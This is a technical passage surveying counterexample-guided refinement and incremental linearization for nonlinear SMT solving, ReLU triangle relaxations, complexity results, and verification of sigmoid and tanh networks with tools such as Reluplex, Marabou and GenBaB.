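*Cooperating Techniques for Solving Nonlinear Real Arithmetic in the cvc5 SMT Solver* (Kremer, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with an independent implementation tested on 11,552 formulas. Incremental linearization alone refuted 5,376 and solved 3,421. A complete algebraic method alone refuted 5,077 and solved 5,001. Combining the algebraic method with the simpler linear lemmas did better on both counts, refuting 5,596 and solving 5,137, and beat every other solver tested.

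Finding solutions remains hard for other methods too. In SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, the best solver, SMT-RAT, found correct solutions for 2,090 of 2,777 formulas of this kind, with a limit of 20 minutes each (*Competition results for the QF_NRA logic in the Model Validation Track*, 2025).

This weakness matters less for safety proofs than one would expect from the numbers. A safe system has no violation to find, and checking a spurious counterexample means refuting a formula, which the method does well. Someone who suspects that a system is unsafe can also run bounded model checking with an exact solver alongside the method.

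### How better lemmas changed the results for integers

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues also built an integer-arithmetic version of the method into MathSAT. In August 2026 Dančo and colleagues revised this version, mainly by adding lemmas specifically for powers. The older approach expresses x³ as the product of x and a new variable for x², so an error in the square carries over into the cube. The revision treats x³ as one unknown and bounds it with secants through the origin. The secant at a positive integer v is the line v²x, which lies below x³ when x > v and above it when x is between 0 and v. Another lemma uses the fact that x is an integer to rule out, for example, values of x³ strictly between 27 and 64.

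With these lemmas, the solver found the three cubes mentioned earlier that add up to 79, those of −19, 35 and −33. That problem belongs to a family of 1,100 from number theory, of which the new solver solved about 585. The best of the four established solvers (Z3, MathSAT, Yices and cvc5) was MathSAT, with 171. Nearly all of the solved problems have solutions. The method is usually weak on such problems, so good lemmas can help even there.

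Dančo and colleagues credit the secants for this result. The new solver runs its linear queries on the same build of Z3 that they tested on its own, so its advantage over Z3 can't come from a faster linear solver. But they didn't test the new solver without the secant lemmas. It also differs from MathSAT in how it repairs wrong candidates and chooses which terms to refine, and these differences may account for some of the improvement.

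On the full set of 25,444 integer formulas, the revision did less well. At best it solved 14,086, more than cvc5 but fewer than Yices, MathSAT and Z3. Z3 solved 19,205. Most of the gap to Z3 is on formulas with solutions, where the revision solved 8,377 and Z3 solved 12,718. Other solvers can write each integer as a fixed number of bits and search for small solutions directly. The revision refuted 5,709 formulas without solutions, second only to Z3's 6,487.

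The choice of lemmas therefore matters a lot, even though any true lemma keeps the method correct. Kremer and colleagues write that in cvc5, each lemma is easy to prove, but it is hard to find lemmas that help the solver make progress. By default, cvc5 doesn't use tangent lemmas on formulas over the reals, because it tends to keep generating them endlessly in cases that the algebraic method finishes quickly.

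### Four conditions for success

The results and the algorithm suggest four conditions under which the method does well:

1. The system is mostly linear, with few nonlinear terms.
2. A small piecewise-linear invariant is enough to prove the property.
3. Each lemma permanently removes a large amount of spurious behavior.
4. Each query about the abstract system is cheap.

Cimatti and colleagues propose the first two conditions as possible explanations, but they don't say that the invariant must be small. That is an inference from how IC3 works, since it has to find the invariant piece by piece. They also say that one reason for their design is that its queries take little compute, but treating this as a condition for success is an inference, and so is the condition about lemmas.

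Their example of a mostly linear system is a simulation of a transport aircraft. It is weak evidence for refinement, because iSAT3, k-induction with Z3 and the fixed abstraction also proved both of its benchmarks. The HyComp systems are better evidence, since incremental linearization proved three of them safe and the fixed abstraction proved only one. The HYST results also show that a system that is not mostly linear can still be proved safe if it has a simple invariant.

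A piecewise-linear invariant combines linear inequalities, so the region it describes has flat boundaries. Some true properties cannot be proved with such an invariant, even when the system is linear. Suppose each step rotates the point (x, y) around the origin, with x' = 0.6x − 0.8y and y' = 0.8x + 0.6y. Starting from (1, 0), the point stays on the unit circle, so x never exceeds 1 and the property x ≤ 1.5 always holds. But the rotation angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so a run from any point comes arbitrarily close to every other point at the same distance from the origin. An inductive polygon would have to contain the whole circle through its farthest corner, which is impossible because its edges are straight.

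The proof becomes possible if each step also moves the point closer to the origin. If the distance shrinks by 10% per step, a regular polygon with seven sides is inductive for any angle of rotation. If it shrinks by only 1%, a regular polygon needs 23 sides to be inductive for every angle. The number of sides the invariant needs therefore depends on how quickly the state moves toward the origin, as well as on how nonlinear the system is.

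The lemma condition depends on how precise the proof has to be. In the example with z = xy, the property leaves a wide margin, so one tangent lemma bounds the product well enough in every later state, however large x and y become. Tangents to x² at points a distance h apart leave a gap of up to (h/2)² below the curve. Keeping the gap to 0.01 for x between 0 and 10 takes 50 tangents, and 0.0001 takes 500. If a proof needs that much precision, each new lemma removes only a little spurious behavior.

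More lemmas also make each query slower, so the last two conditions can conflict. Dančo and colleagues describe this tradeoff, noting that tight lemmas reduce the number of rounds while lemmas that need little computation keep each round fast. This is why their congruence axioms, although true, did more harm than good.

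## What does the refinement step become for ReLU networks?

A tangent lemma makes the approximation of a product exact along two lines but not elsewhere, so there is always more to refine. ReLU, by contrast, is piecewise linear, so linear arithmetic can express r = ReLU(v) exactly as a choice between two phases. A solver could use that formula from the start, but it may have to consider every combination of phases before it can answer.

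Counterexample-guided refinement can still help by delaying that work. It starts with a loose linear description of every neuron, looks for a violation, and makes a neuron's description exact only if the violation gives that neuron a wrong value. If a proof needs exact descriptions of only 10 of a network's 300 neurons, the other 290 can stay loose.

### The triangle relaxation

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) described the loose version that most later work uses. It needs pre-activation bounds, which are numbers l and u that the neuron's input v always lies between. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and r = v. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and r = 0. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u is undecided and needs a relaxation.

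The inequalities r ≥ 0 and r ≥ v hold everywhere. Since ReLU is convex, the upper limit is the secant through the two end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). The three inequalities are therefore

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners are on the graph of ReLU, so any convex region that contains the graph also contains the triangle. Therefore, no set of linear inequalities in v and r alone can be tighter. The relaxation is loosest at v = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows any output up to −lu/(u − l).

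Ehlers gets the first bounds by interval arithmetic. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between −2 and 3. He then uses linear programming to minimize and maximize each neuron's value over the relaxed network, which gives tighter bounds and so smaller triangles. Repeating this step can tighten the bounds further.

### A spurious violation in the running example

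Let r₁ = ReLU(x) and r₂ = ReLU(−x). Substituting the controller into the plant gives

x' = 3x − 2.5r₁ + 2.5r₂

When x is between −1 and 1, so are the inputs of both neurons, and the triangles are

- r₁ ≥ 0, r₁ ≥ x, r₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
- r₂ ≥ 0, r₂ ≥ −x, r₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

At x = 0 both neurons output 0, and the next state is 0. But the triangles also allow r₁ = 0 with r₂ = 0.5, which gives x' = 1.25. This is outside the safe set, so the relaxed system has a spurious violation.

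Incremental linearization would now search for a linear inequality that is true of ReLU(−x) but false at x = 0, r₂ = 0.5. No unconditional inequality in x and r₂ alone does this, because the point lies halfway between (−1, 1) and (1, 0), which are both on the graph of ReLU(−x), and a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds halfway between them. To remove the point, the inequality must either come with a condition or involve the other neuron as well.

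The natural condition is the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, the bounds on x become 0 and 1, the triangles shrink to line segments, and r₁ = x and r₂ = 0. If x ≤ 0, then r₁ = 0 and r₂ = −x. In both cases x' = 0.5x, so one case split at 0 proves the property.

After a split at −0.5, both neurons are exact between −1 and −0.5, where their phases are known. Between −0.5 and 1 both are still undecided, and at x = 0 the triangle allows r₂ to be as large as 1/3. The next state can then reach 0.83 instead of 1.25. This is enough to prove the property, which leaves a wide margin at x = 0, but not the stronger claim that x' ≤ 0.5x, which is also true of the loop. The stronger claim allows no error at x = 0, and any piece with 0 in its interior leaves some. A split at 0 therefore proves the claim immediately, while no number of splits at other points can prove it.

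Tightening the bounds can sometimes replace the split. In *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) add the violation to the relaxed constraints and use linear programming to find where it could occur. In the running example, the relaxation allows x' ≥ 1 only when x is between −1/7 and 1/3. Triangles built on those bounds are much smaller and limit x' to at most 0.25, which contradicts x' ≥ 1. The same holds for x' ≤ −1 by symmetry, which proves the property even though both neurons are still undecided.

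The method can also stop making progress. For the claim x' ≤ 0.5x, the relaxation allows violations at every x strictly between −1 and 1, so linear programming returns the old bounds and the next round starts from them again. Yang and colleagues accept that their method is incomplete and stop it after a set number of rounds.

### Few lemmas but many cases

In the form that incremental linearization uses, the case split is a pair of conditional lemmas:

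- If v ≤ 0, then r ≤ 0.
- If v ≥ 0, then r ≤ v.

Together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ v, the two lemmas define ReLU exactly. Any candidate that gives a neuron too high a value violates one of them, and once both have been added, every later candidate gives that neuron the correct value. A network with n neurons therefore needs at most 2n such lemmas, whereas there is no such limit for products.

Refinement of the network therefore always ends, though the search for an invariant may not. When every neuron is exact, we are left with a piecewise-linear transition system, and Schilling and Zimmermann showed that no algorithm can decide safety for all such systems.

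Each lemma is also a conditional, so the solver still has to work out which branch applies. With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, or phase patterns.

Many activation patterns are impossible, however. The running example has four conceivable patterns, but x and −x can't both be positive, and both neurons are inactive only at x = 0. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general bound. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each divides its input space into at most on the order of n^(hd) regions and is linear on each region.

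For a small controller, the bound on the number of regions is far below 2ⁿ. With two state variables and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron changes phase along a line in the plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, whereas 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The bound becomes too large to be useful as networks grow. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, it is about 10⁵¹, even ignoring constant factors. Froese and colleagues also show that essentially no algorithm can do better than going through all the regions in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time.

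Bounded model checking over k time steps puts k copies of the network into one formula, which raises the limit from 2ⁿ to 2^(kn) patterns. IC3 uses one copy per query, so the limit for each query stays at 2ⁿ, but it makes many more queries.

### Why the worst case is hard

No clever choice of splits is likely to avoid the exponential worst case, because the problem is NP-complete even for one pass through the network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a proof that turns logical formulas into networks. The formulas are lists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies every clause. For this clause the network computes

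y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 0 if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all m clauses. Its output can be m only if some choice satisfies the whole formula, so a verifier that could quickly determine whether the output can be m could also solve the logical problem quickly.

A network's inputs are real numbers, though, so the proof also has to exclude inputs like 0.5. Katz and colleagues try to do this by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to be between 0 and ε. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = 0.5, for example, the result is 0. Requiring the result to equal ε would work, since for x between 0 and 1 it does so only at 0 and 1.

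Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired problems in this part of the proof. They also found a gap in the other half, which must show that every violation has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate without showing that it can be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phase of each neuron. Once all the phases are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

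Restricting the network's shape doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs, n, has a fixed limit, but only because 2ⁿ is then bounded by a constant.

The problem is also hard for very narrow networks if they are deep. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove NP-completeness for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. Their proof stores all the true-or-false values of a formula in the digits of that input, and successive layers read them off. The problem can be solved in polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity is open for two or three.

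A narrow network run in a loop becomes harder to verify as the number of steps grows. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) ask whether a width-four network whose output is its next input can get from some start in a given box to a target box within T steps. This problem is NP-complete if its size is taken to grow in proportion to T. It is NEXP-complete, and so provably not solvable in polynomial time, if T is written as an ordinary number, because a few digits can then represent a huge number of steps. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

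*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can be hard even when a network's weights do not line up perfectly. Under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network when random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to each weight and bias. The proof uses networks that encode logical formulas with enough margin that the noise rarely changes the answer. The theorem does not establish how hard trained controllers usually are to verify.

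### Lazy splitting in Reluplex and Marabou

Experimental evidence for trained networks is more encouraging. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex was an early solver that delayed its case splits. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, which assigns each variable a value and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron separate input and output variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It then changes one of them to match the other, which may violate a linear constraint that it must then repair. It splits a neuron into its two phases only after repairing that neuron five times.

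Their example uses the same two hidden neurons as the running example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), but the output is their sum. The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. The output is too small, so it becomes 0.5.
2. The sum no longer fits, so the output of ReLU(x) becomes 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, so it becomes 0.5 too.
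4. The network's input x must equal it, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The input of ReLU(−x) becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

This solution is correct, and Reluplex found it without splitting. The wrong values along the way play the same role as spurious counterexamples in CEGAR, since they show which neurons to repair. But a repair only changes the current values and adds no lemma, so the same error can come back later. This is why Reluplex needs the limit of five.

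Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex mainly on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones that consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one property, Reluplex completed the proof on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network on average. Across the ten properties they tested, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network. They often saw that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds fixed the phases of all the rest.

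The Reluplex paper also compares its solver with five others on eight simpler queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the optimizer Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. MathSAT is also the solver that Cimatti and colleagues built incremental linearization into, so a good solver for linear arithmetic isn't necessarily good at ReLU networks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lazy splitting, because Reluplex uses fast floating-point arithmetic while the SMT solvers use exact arithmetic. Gurobi's logs give clearer evidence about splitting, because Gurobi finished quickly whenever it needed no case splits and ran out of time whenever it did.

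Ehlers' solver, from the same year, is closer to CEGAR as the earlier sections describe it. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, chooses phases for some neurons, and the rest keep their triangles. Before each new choice, linear programming checks whether the relaxed network still allows a violation. If the relaxed network doesn't allow one, the solver looks for a small set of phase choices that caused the conflict and permanently rules out that combination. In a network of 300 neurons, a conflict between 5 phases rules out 2²⁹⁵ phase patterns.

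Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and still splits lazily. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version, in which a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex's repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up all the neurons' errors and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it fails, Marabou splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. It also recomputes the whole network's bounds after each split, which may fix more phases. Current branch-and-bound tools combine splits and bounds in much the same way.

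Marabou 2.0 includes a solver based on incremental linearization, but only for sigmoid and tanh. It relies on case splits for ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions.

### Bounds that hold only in part of the state space

All of these tools check one pass through a network from a given set of inputs, so they can compute l and u once at the start. A transition relation T has no such input set, because it describes steps from every state, including states that the loop never reaches, where the upper edge of the triangle may be false. For −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the upper edge is r₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 2 this requires r₁ ≤ 1.5, but ReLU(2) = 2.

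Adding such an edge to T can produce a false proof. Suppose the controller in the running example is weaker, with 1.5 in place of 2.5, so that x' = 1.5x. Starting from 1, the state goes to 1.5 and then 2.25, so the property that x stays between −2 and 2 is false. If both upper edges are added to T, they require r₁ ≤ 1.25 at x = 1.5, while r₁ ≥ x requires r₁ ≥ 1.5. No value of r₁ satisfies both, so the state 1.5 has no successor and the run ends before reaching 2.25. From states between −1 and 1, the next state is always between −1.5 and 1.5, so IC3 would report that the system is safe.

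Tangent lemmas for products don't have this problem, because they are true for all values of x and y. The inequalities r ≥ 0 and r ≥ v and the two conditional lemmas for the phases don't have it either, so all of these can go into T as they are.

The upper edge needs a guard, which is a condition that limits it to the states where its bounds are valid:

If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, then r₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and r₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

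One guard on the state is enough for all the neurons in a deep network if their bounds were computed from the same box of states. Alternatively, if we first prove that the state never leaves the box, the edges are true in every reachable state and can go into T without a guard.

In the running example, that alternative isn't available because staying in the box is the property to be proved. The guarded version still works. It isn't circular, because an induction check considers only steps that start in the safe set, where the guard is true, and tests whether they also end there.

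The same care is necessary after a case split, since the tighter bounds in one case may be wrong in the other. When Marabou writes out a proof, it attaches each new bound to the node of the split tree where it was derived and uses it only below that node. IC3 has no such tree, and a lemma in T applies to every later query, so any bound that depends on a split must include that split's condition in its guard.

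Implicit predicate abstraction also requires the guard's limits on x to be predicates, because it allows jumps between steps. If x ≤ 1 is not a predicate, an abstract run may jump from x = 0.9 to x = 1.1, where the guard is false and the upper edge no longer limits r₁. In the running example, both −1 ≤ x and x ≤ 1 occur in the property, so they are predicates from the start. If the bounds come from a smaller box, its limits have to become predicates too.

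## Does the method carry over to smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh?

Two conditional lemmas describe a ReLU neuron exactly, so it needs no further refinement. No finite set of linear lemmas can do this for sigmoid or tanh, because their graphs contain no straight segments. Like products, these activations can therefore always be refined further. We can get the lemmas by writing the activation in terms of exponentials, which incremental linearization already handles, or by treating the activation as an unknown function with its own lemmas.

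### Lemmas for exponentials

Cimatti and colleagues replace exp(x) with an unknown function fexp(x) and first check each candidate against four facts. The exponential is always positive, equals 1 at x = 0, is greater than x + 1 everywhere else, and increases with x. If a candidate satisfies all four but its value is still wrong, they exclude it with a tangent or a secant.

The tangent at x = 2 has both height and slope e², which is irrational, so a linear solver can't represent it exactly. The method therefore draws its lines on polynomials that lie just below or just above the curve. They come from the Taylor series

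Pₙ(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … + xⁿ/n!

For positive x, all the omitted terms are positive, so Pₙ(x) is a lower bound. Dividing Pₙ(x) by 1 − xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)! gives an upper bound, as long as n is large enough to make the divisor positive. With x = 1 and n = 4, this gives the earlier bounds of 65/24 and 325/119. For negative x, Pₙ(x) is a lower bound when n is odd and an upper bound when n is even. The procedure increases n until the two bounds are close enough.

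Suppose a candidate has x = 2 and fexp(2) = 4. This agrees with the simple facts, since 4 > 3, but the true value is about 7.389. The exponential is convex and the candidate's value is too low, so a tangent excludes it. In an example from the paper, the tangent to P₇ at x = 2 gives

fexp(x) ≥ 155/21 + (331/45)(x − 2)

The two fractions are about 7.381 and 7.356, slightly less than e². This line is below the exponential for every x, so the lemma needs no condition. If the candidate's value is too high, say 9, the method needs a secant, such as "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, then fexp(x) ≤ 1 + 3.2x". This limits fexp(2) to at most 7.4, but the lemma must include the condition because the bound holds only between the two end points.

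The exponential is convex everywhere, but other functions change from convex to concave. For these, the procedure first checks whether the function is convex or concave at the candidate's point. It then chooses a polynomial that curves the same way there, and it never draws a secant across an inflection point.

### Writing tanh with one exponential and one product

The solver MathSAT has built-in lemmas only for exponentials and sines, so a tanh neuron has to be expressed through them. By definition, tanh(v) is (exp(v) − exp(−v)) / (exp(v) + exp(−v)). Multiplying top and bottom by exp(v) leaves only exp(2v), so y = tanh(v) is equivalent to

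w = exp(2v) and y(w + 1) = w − 1

Each neuron therefore requires one exponential and one product, yw. The sigmoid also needs one of each, with w = exp(v) and y(w + 1) = w. A network with 300 such neurons adds 300 of each to T.

A smooth version of the running example shows the extra work involved. The plant is still x' = 3x + u, but the controller is a single tanh neuron with u = −3 tanh(x). The loop is then x' = 3x − 3y with y = tanh(x), and the property is again that x stays between −1 and 1. It holds with some margin, since the next state from x = 1 is about 0.715.

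The proof is short with lemmas about tanh itself. For x ≥ 0, tanh is concave, and its tangent at 0 gives y ≤ x, so x' ≥ 0. The secant from 0 to 1 gives y ≥ 0.76x when 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, so x' ≤ 3x − 2.28x = 0.72x. The mirror images of these two lemmas cover negative x, for a total of four lemmas.

The encoding needs more lemmas. For x between 0 and 1, w goes from 1 to about 7.389 and y from 0 to about 0.762. The tangent lemmas at the corners of that box allow y to be as low as 0.119(w − 1). Even if the exponential were exact, x' could reach 1.008 at x ≈ 0.72, just outside the safe set. The proof therefore needs at least one more lemma about the product, plus several tangents to keep the exponential accurate enough. The gap widens for larger inputs. When v goes from 0 to 10, w goes from 1 to about 485 million while y stays between 0 and 1.

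The encoding also makes it hard to confirm true violations. Cimatti and colleagues' test for solutions with irrational values fixes every variable at a rational number, but w must equal exp(2v), which is irrational for every rational v other than 0. The test therefore fails on almost every true violation involving a tanh neuron. If the initial state determines the whole closed-loop run, a tool can instead start from the candidate's initial state, compute bounds on every activation and later state, and report a violation if the bounds for some state lie entirely outside the safe set.

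### A lemma for the activation itself

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori et al., 2022) avoids exponentials altogether. Its lemma applies to any S-shaped activation ρ whose input v lies between known bounds l and u. Suppose a candidate gives the neuron input p and output q, where q ≠ ρ(p). Then some function h, made of two straight segments that meet at (p, ρ(p)), separates the point (p, q) from the whole curve between l and u. If q is too high, the lemma is y ≤ h(v), where y is the neuron's output. If q is too low, it is y ≥ h(v).

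Such a function always exists. If the value is too high, h has to stay above the curve. An S-shaped function never decreases, so a flat line at height ρ(p) is above the curve everywhere to the left of p. To the right, a line through the same point that is as steep as the steepest part of the curve is always above it. The remaining question is how much closer to the curve the two segments can get.

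Take the sigmoid and the spurious point (1, 0.9). The true value at 1 is about 0.731, and the tangent there has slope 0.197. If the input is between −2 and 2, this tangent is above the curve on the whole interval, so one line is enough:

y ≤ 0.731 + 0.197(v − 1)

(The constants are rounded here. An implementation has to round them upward, or the lemma would exclude true points.)

If the input can range from −4 to 2, the same line fails. It crosses the curve near v = −2.22, and at v = −4 it would require y to be at most −0.25, although the sigmoid is about 0.018 there. The right segment can keep the slope 0.197, but the left segment's slope can be at most about 0.143, the slope of the line from (−4, 0.018) to (1, 0.731).

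A single line could also have excluded 0.9, because the smallest convex region containing this part of the curve goes up only to about 0.745 at v = 1. The two-segment lemma can also exclude a wrong value of 0.74, which no single line can do because that value lies inside the region. However, the lemma requires the solver to decide whether v is to the left or right of p. The conditional ReLU lemmas require the same kind of case split, but the two-segment lemma makes the neuron exact only at p.

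Wu and colleagues' formula for the left segment in this case is more conservative than necessary. It picks a slope no greater than the curve's smallest slope on that side, which means at most 0.018 on [−4, 1]. At v = 0 the lemma then allows outputs up to 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the best slope and a true value of 0.5. The best slope for this segment is always the smaller of the tangent's slope at p and the slope of the line from p to the curve's left end point. Finding it doesn't require the search that Wu and colleagues suggest for better slopes.

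Like the triangle's upper edge, a bound that depends on l and u needs a guard before it can go into a transition relation, but the S-shaped lemma has a version that needs no guard. For the point above, the flat left segment gives "if v ≤ 1, then y ≤ 0.731", and the tangent gives "if v ≥ 1, then y ≤ 0.731 + 0.197(v − 1)". Both are true for every v because the sigmoid is concave to the right of 0. They are weaker than the guarded lemma to the left of p, but IC3 can use them in every state.

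### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested the lemma on image classifiers, not controllers. Each test concerns a single pass through a network from a limited set of inputs, so none involves an invariant. In most of the tests, the input first goes through a second network that produces altered versions of a given image, such as sheared or foggy ones. That network's last layer has one sigmoid for each number in the image, or 784 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 3,072 for the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. The other activations are ReLUs.

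The procedure starts by bounding each sigmoid with one upper and one lower line from the bound-propagation method CROWN. Marabou then searches for a violation and handles the ReLUs by case splits. If the violation is spurious, the procedure adds a lemma for each sigmoid with a wrong value. It adds at most 30 lemmas in the first round and doubles this limit in each later round. A higher limit can save rounds but can also overload the solver. On ten MNIST problems, the procedure solved all ten with a starting limit of 10 that grew by half each round, but only seven with a starting limit of 50 and the same growth.

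The experiments mainly measured the strongest alteration under which the classifier provably keeps its answer, on a scale set by the second network. On the first of ten pairs of networks, the average was 0.104 with bound propagation alone, 0.139 when Marabou split the ReLUs but kept the two fixed lines for each sigmoid, and 0.157 with refinement. The average rose on all ten pairs. About two thirds of the total gain on the first pair came from splitting the ReLUs. Refinement on that pair took 1.5 rounds on average, but a proof at the largest certified strength took 84 seconds instead of 8.

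Wu and colleagues also tried a finer approximation from the start, with two or three segments above and below every sigmoid. They report that it was much slower than refining on demand. It also certified weaker alterations on all six MNIST pairs, and on five it did worse than the two fixed lines. Most of the added segments evidently slowed the solver without excluding anything relevant.

Another test checked whether small changes to the pixels could change the output of four existing sigmoid classifiers for MNIST. This time the starting bounds came from PRIMA, a method that bounds several neurons jointly. Each network classifies 99 of the first 100 test images correctly. Refinement raised the number of verified images from 52 to 65 on a network with six layers of 100 neurons, and from 57 to 96 on one with nine such layers.

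The second of these results can't be entirely right. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran an attack on the same network, searching for small changes that alter its answer, and found that at most 92 images could be robust. If both teams used the same settings, at least four of the 96 proofs are false. Wu and colleagues proved their lemmas for the sigmoid, so the fault is probably in the implementation or the test setup, but Shi and colleagues don't identify it. The other three results are within the limits set by the attack.

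### Branch-and-bound for general nonlinearities

Later work improved on these results by splitting instead of adding lemmas. Shi and colleagues built their method, GenBaB, into α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation. Without GenBaB, α,β-CROWN could split only ReLUs. On a set of sigmoid problems from the 2021 competition for network verifiers, it solved 29 of 35 and always stopped before the five-minute limit, because it had no way to continue when its first bounds were too loose. Wu and colleagues' refinement solved 30.

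GenBaB first computes linear bounds for the whole network. If they don't prove the property, it picks a neuron whose input lies between l and u, chooses a point p between them, and treats [l, p] and [p, u] as separate subproblems. The lines that bound the activation can fit the curve more closely on each shorter interval. GenBaB discards the subproblems that the new bounds prove and splits the others again.

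For a ReLU, the only sensible place to split is 0. For a smooth function, GenBaB splits at the point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts, rather than at the midpoint, which may fall where the curve is already almost straight. It computes p for many pairs of l and u before any verification starts and stores the results in a table. For sigmoid networks, this took 49 seconds.

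GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound, not by using a counterexample. For each estimate, it reuses linear bounds saved from the first pass and recalculates only the layer after the split, so this takes little time even for many neurons.

The next table shows how many images each method verified on the four MNIST networks. The last column gives the limit set by the attack. ConvSmall is a small convolutional network, a type commonly used for images.

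| Network | PRIMA, as run by Wu and colleagues | PRIMA with refinement | α,β-CROWN without splits | GenBaB | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 52 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| 9 layers of 100 | 57 | 96 (not valid) | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 65 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| ConvSmall | 56 | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |

The hardware and time limits differed, so small differences in the results mean little. But on two of the networks, α,β-CROWN verified more images without any splits than PRIMA did with refinement. α,β-CROWN optimizes the position of its lines around each activation, which helped more on these networks than adding lemmas to a worse initial relaxation. On the nine-layer network, splitting verified no additional images, which Shi and colleagues attribute to initial bounds that were too loose for splitting to fix.

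They also trained new networks on CIFAR-10. For each network, they kept up to 100 images, excluding any that were very easy or that an attack had already refuted. On networks with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of verified images from 28 to 58 for sigmoid and from 25 to 49 for tanh. With six layers of tanh neurons, the number rose only from 6 to 10.

Most of the improvement came from a better choice of which neuron to split. On the four-layer sigmoid network, the number of verified images was 34 with a simpler selection rule adapted from ReLU verifiers and 57 with the new rule, and optimizing the splitting points added one more. This optimization helped more with some other activations, raising the number from 74 to 82 for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

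The test closest to a control problem concerns electricity grids. A network takes the demand for power and returns a plan for the power plants, and the property is that the plan satisfies the grid's physical equations within some tolerance. Those equations contain sines, squares and products, so the verifier has to handle a network followed by nonlinear equations, as in one step of a closed loop. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 when it ran without splits.

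A model checker could reuse GenBaB's tighter lines only if it guarded them with the limits of their subproblem. The two-segment lemma is easier to reuse because it needs only one guard for the whole interval from l to u.

### Why refinement may never end

Refinement always ends for a single pass through a ReLU network, but for smooth activations there may be no algorithm that always ends with the right answer. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that deciding verification questions for such networks is equivalent to Tarski's open problem about real arithmetic with exponentials. Their theorem covers networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common activation NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1).

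One direction of the proof uses encodings like the one above. Every activation can be written with exponentials and products, so an algorithm that could decide arithmetic with exponentials could also decide questions about these networks.

The other direction requires building multiplication and exponentials out of activations. The key step is to obtain the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse of the sigmoid is ln(x) − ln(1 − x), twice the inverse of tanh is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), and NLReLU(x) is ln(1 + x). Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third gives ln(x). For x ≥ 1, ln(x) is NLReLU(x − 1). Then c = ab for positive numbers becomes the linear equation ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b), and y = exp(x) becomes x = ln(y).

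Tarski's problem also covers statements with "for all", while verifying a network only requires deciding whether a violating input exists. Isac and colleagues bridge this gap with an earlier theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie, so an algorithm that could always verify these networks would settle Tarski's problem.

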